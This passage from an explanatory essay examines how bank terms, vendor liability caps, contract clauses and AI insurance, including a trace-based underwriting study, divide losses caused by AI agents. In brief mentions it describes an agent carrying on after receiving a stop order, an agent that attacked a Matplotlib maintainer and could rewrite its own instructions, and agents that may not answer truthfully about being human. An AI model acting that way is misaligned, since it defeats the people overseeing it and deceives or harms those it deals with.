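The website terms also require an agent to answer truthfully whenever somebody asks whether it is human. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* objects that no language model can do this every time. PromptArmor sells security products, but the objection is fair, because a customer could break the terms through an answer they never saw.

Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, responsibility for losses depends more directly on an operational decision. The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and doesn't monitor the agent's transactions. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission has to keep proof and show it on request, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. If a customer switches an agent off at eight on Friday evening but doesn't tell the bank until nine on Monday morning, the customer bears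 any loss caused by a second copy that is still running during those 61 hours.

A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a good reason to require notice, but a weaker one for making customers pay when they have done everything right. Colliander quotes a consultant, Elaine Duffus, who asked what happens if a customer can prove that an agent received the order to stop but carried on by itself.

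The banks' terms apply only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, a US federal rule, generally limits a consumer's loss from a stolen card to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days. Banks can be liable for unauthorised transactions from consumer accounts, as Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer had given access to whoever made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents American retail banks, argues that consumers who hand over their payment details may therefore be liable for purchases they didn't intend.

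No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as a person with access. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. The wholesaler couldn't rely on Regulation E anyway, because its account isn't a consumer account. If its agent paid a false invoice, its contract with the bank would matter much more.

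### A $400,000 loss under a $60,000 cap

Suppose the wholesaler pays its vendor $60,000 a year. The vendor promises in the contract that the agent will work as the manual describes. The contract excludes liability for lost profit and caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Over ten hours, the agent buys $250,000 of goods that the wholesaler can neither return nor sell. With its money tied up, the wholesaler can't fill other orders and loses $150,000 of profit, so its total loss is $400,000.

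| What went wrong | Claim after excluding lost profit | Vendor pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't work as promised, and the wholesaler monitored it properly | $250,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| The agent worked as promised, but the wholesaler gave it a bad instruction and ignored the alerts | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The agent didn't work as promised, and poor monitoring caused half the loss | $125,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |

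The wholesaler recovers only 15% of its loss even when the agent was entirely at fault. It recovers the same amount when its own monitoring caused half the loss, assuming the court divides the blame before applying the cap. The vendor pays $60,000 whenever it is responsible for at least 24% of the $250,000, so even a long legal dispute over whether its share was 40% or 90% would not change the payment.

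The exclusion can matter more than the cap. If the agent had wrongly cancelled orders instead of placing them, and the whole $400,000 were lost profit, the vendor would pay nothing.

### The argument over caps

A vendor can't see how each customer uses its agent, so it can't price each customer's risk. Two firms may pay the same $60,000, although one uses the agent to buy napkins and the other uses it to buy parts for gas boilers. Without a cap on its liability, the vendor would have to charge both firms enough to cover the risk from the boiler parts.

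One mistake could also ruin the vendor. With 2,000 customers each paying $60,000 a year, its annual revenue is $120 million. If a bad update cost every customer $400,000, the total loss would be $800 million. The cap would limit what the vendor owes to $120 million, still a full year's revenue.

A cap also gives the deployer a strong reason to monitor its agent. In the example, the stock loss grows by $25,000 an hour and passes the $60,000 cap in less than two and a half hours, after which the wholesaler bears any further stock losses. If the wholesaler stopped the agent after two hours, the vendor would owe the full $50,000 of stock losses.

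The deployer replies that the vendor loses its own reason to act at the same point. Once the claim reaches $60,000, restoring the old model no longer reduces what the vendor owes that customer, although the vendor may still care about its reputation. The deployer also can't inspect the model or prevent a remote update. The vendor can price the risk without watching every order. It could ask customers what their agents buy, charge more for gas parts and sell a higher cap to those who want one.

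Both arguments are sound, but they concern different losses, which a single cap treats alike. The vendor can't price the risk of instructions it never sees, but, as the deployer argues, it can foresee and test its own updates.

### Clauses that follow the operational decisions

The parties could instead make payment depend on who controlled the decision that caused the loss. The time limits here are only illustrations:

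| Clause | What each side promises | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The vendor keeps complete logs for a year and lets the wholesaler copy them | If the vendor can't produce a log, the contract presumes that the agent was at fault |
| Notice of updates | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available | The vendor pays for losses from an unannounced change, up to a higher cap |
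| Incident notice | Each side reports a serious fault within four hours of discovering it | Whoever reports late pays for the losses that the delay caused |
| Tested stop function | The vendor supplies a stop that works within five minutes, and both sides test it every quarter | The vendor pays if the stop fails, and the wholesaler pays if nobody uses it |
| Duties divided by control | The vendor answers for the model and its updates, and the wholesaler for instructions, permissions and responses to alerts | Each side pays for losses from its own part |

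Suppose an unannounced update caused the $250,000 of stock losses, and the contract has a separate cap of $300,000 for such updates. If the agent sent no alert, the vendor pays the full $250,000 instead of the $60,000 it would pay under the ordinary cap. If the wholesaler received a clear alert after two hours and did not act on it, the vendor pays $50,000 for those two hours and the wholesaler bears the other $200,000. The wholesaler is then $10,000 worse off than under the ordinary cap, so it has a reason to act on the alert.

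These clauses work only if the two companies can agree on what happened, so access to the logs matters most. A customer also needs bargaining power to get such clauses. A firm that pays $60,000 a year may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but a trade association negotiating for hundreds of such firms might get better ones.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could cover some of the losses above a cap, but Xu and colleagues note that existing cyber and software policies mainly cover break-ins, outages and errors in professional services. When the wholesaler's agent buys too much stock, there has been no break-in, outage or bad advice to a client, so the wholesaler might find that none of its policies applies.

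A general liability policy might cover the cook's burns if it doesn't mention AI, but insurers have begun to add exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. An insurer can add one when a policy is renewed, so a deployer needs to check the new wording each year.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits an agent that deteriorates after an update better than one that has always made one dangerous mistake in 200,000 actions, because the second agent is performing as expected.

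The vendor's cap also affects the deployer's insurer. An insurer that pays for a customer's loss can usually take over the customer's claim, but it gets no better rights than the customer had. If an insurer covered the wholesaler's whole $400,000, it could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. The cook's accident insurer would be in a better position because the cap doesn't apply to the cook's injury claim, and Article 5(2) of the directive lets whoever takes over an injured person's claim pursue it.

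Insurers also face the risk that many customers will make claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $400,000 in a year. It can expect to pay about $4 million. If the losses are unrelated, it will probably pay between $1 million and $7 million. If all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a bad update that hits them all, the average is still $4 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $400 million. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that adding more customers doesn't remove this shared risk. They conclude that insurers need coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support.

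### Setting a price for each task

Xu and colleagues propose a way to price the remaining risk, which they call trace-economic underwriting. They argue that an insurer shouldn't charge one price for a product, because a model that does no harm in a test can cause ruinous losses at a bank. Their unit of risk is one customer's use of an agent for one task, together with the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions during that task.

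The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on five measures: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it occurs in the task, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The score for irreversibility multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Fixed rules combine these scores with the customer's circumstances to estimate the loss that the insurer would have to pay:

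L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- p is the chance of a claim.
- v is how clearly the record attributes the loss to the agent, from 0 to 1.
- ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps.
- S is the size of the loss.
- D is the deductible, the part the customer pays first.
- C is the policy limit.

For example, suppose the possible loss is $400,000, the deductible is $10,000, the limit is $250,000 and the customer's share is 10%. If the chance of a claim is 1% and v is 0.8, the expected payment is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $250,000 = $1,800. Incomplete logs would lower v and therefore the expected payment, but only because they would make it harder for the customer to prove a claim.

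Because there aren't yet enough real insurance claims to test such a method, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer and added 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. They used 31 public cases to judge how large losses might be, and 10,037 recorded security incidents to check that their categories covered the ways losses occur.

In the simulation, a single price per product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would tend to leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

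The $569 figure probably makes the method look better than it is. The simulation generated each trace from the true chance of failure plus some noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of only 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A less transparent machine-learning model reached 0.676.

The experts' check of the dollar estimates is also weaker than it first appears. A reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but saw them already filled in. The reviewed file marks the reasoning behind the loss estimate as fully endorsed in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. Xu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as final insurance rates.

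Their most useful result for deployers concerns prevention. Better prices alone left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss to somebody else. The losses fell when the same scores led to a review before a risky action:

| Rule for the 1,000 real traces | Share of tasks interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
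| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the recommendation of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

In a calculation that used assumed effects of review, the rule based on expected savings cut the worst losses by 72% compared with no intervention. Nobody observed reviewers preventing real losses, so the ranking of the three rules is more informative than the exact percentage.

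One worked example shows how prevention can cost less than the losses it avoids. An agent repairs the way a program reads dates, then converts the records in a live database. Of its ten actions, only the repair and the conversion change anything. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1% and the amount at stake is $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. With a charge for unusually large losses, the premium is $12,324. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that a review costs a coding firm $80. A review that cut the expected loss by 2%, or about $129, would save more than it cost.

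Even accurate premiums may not keep an insurer solvent. In the simulation, premiums had a 4.5% chance of covering claims and costs. Adding a large charge for the worst losses raised that chance to 79.8% but made the policies too expensive for some customers.

The method works only for agents with a defined role, because an insurer needs similar past tasks for comparison. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that create new goals while running. The wholesaler's agent starts its own orders, but it might qualify because it always does the same kind of work. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer probably wouldn't qualify, because it chose its own projects and could rewrite its instructions.

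### Whether insurance rewards monitoring

The effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium and how much of each loss the customer keeps. In the exposure-window example, faster detection and a faster stop cut the wholesaler's expected loss from $1,040 a month to $40. With one fault every two months, the expected loss per fault falls from $2,080 to $80.

| Insurance | What the wholesaler saves each month by responding faster |
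|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 |
| Fixed premium, with the wholesaler paying the first $500 of each loss | $210 |
| Full cover at a premium of expected losses plus 20% | $1,200 |

If an alarm and someone on call cost $600 a month, the wholesaler would pay for them if it had no insurance or if the insurer fully adjusted the premium, but not under either fixed premium. Insurance that covers the same losses can therefore strengthen or remove the incentive to pay for them, depending on how the premium is set.

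The insurer can adjust the premium only if it knows how well the wholesaler monitors its agent. Xu and colleagues use five measures, none of which records how quickly a person would answer an alert at night. Under their pricing, a deployer would pay a lower premium if it withdrew the agent's power to delete records, but a night rota would not directly lower the premium. An insurer could measure the response time by sending a test alert without warning.

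An insurer could also refuse to pay if the deployer broke a monitoring condition. That would give the deployer a strong reason to keep its promises, but an injured person could go unpaid if the deployer had no money of its own. The insurer could instead pay the injured person first and then recover the money from the deployer.

If premiums rise after every reported fault, a deployer might stop reporting small faults, even though an insurer needs those reports to spot a dangerous update early. The insurer could avoid this by charging nothing extra for a fault that the deployer reported within a day and stopped before it hurt anyone.
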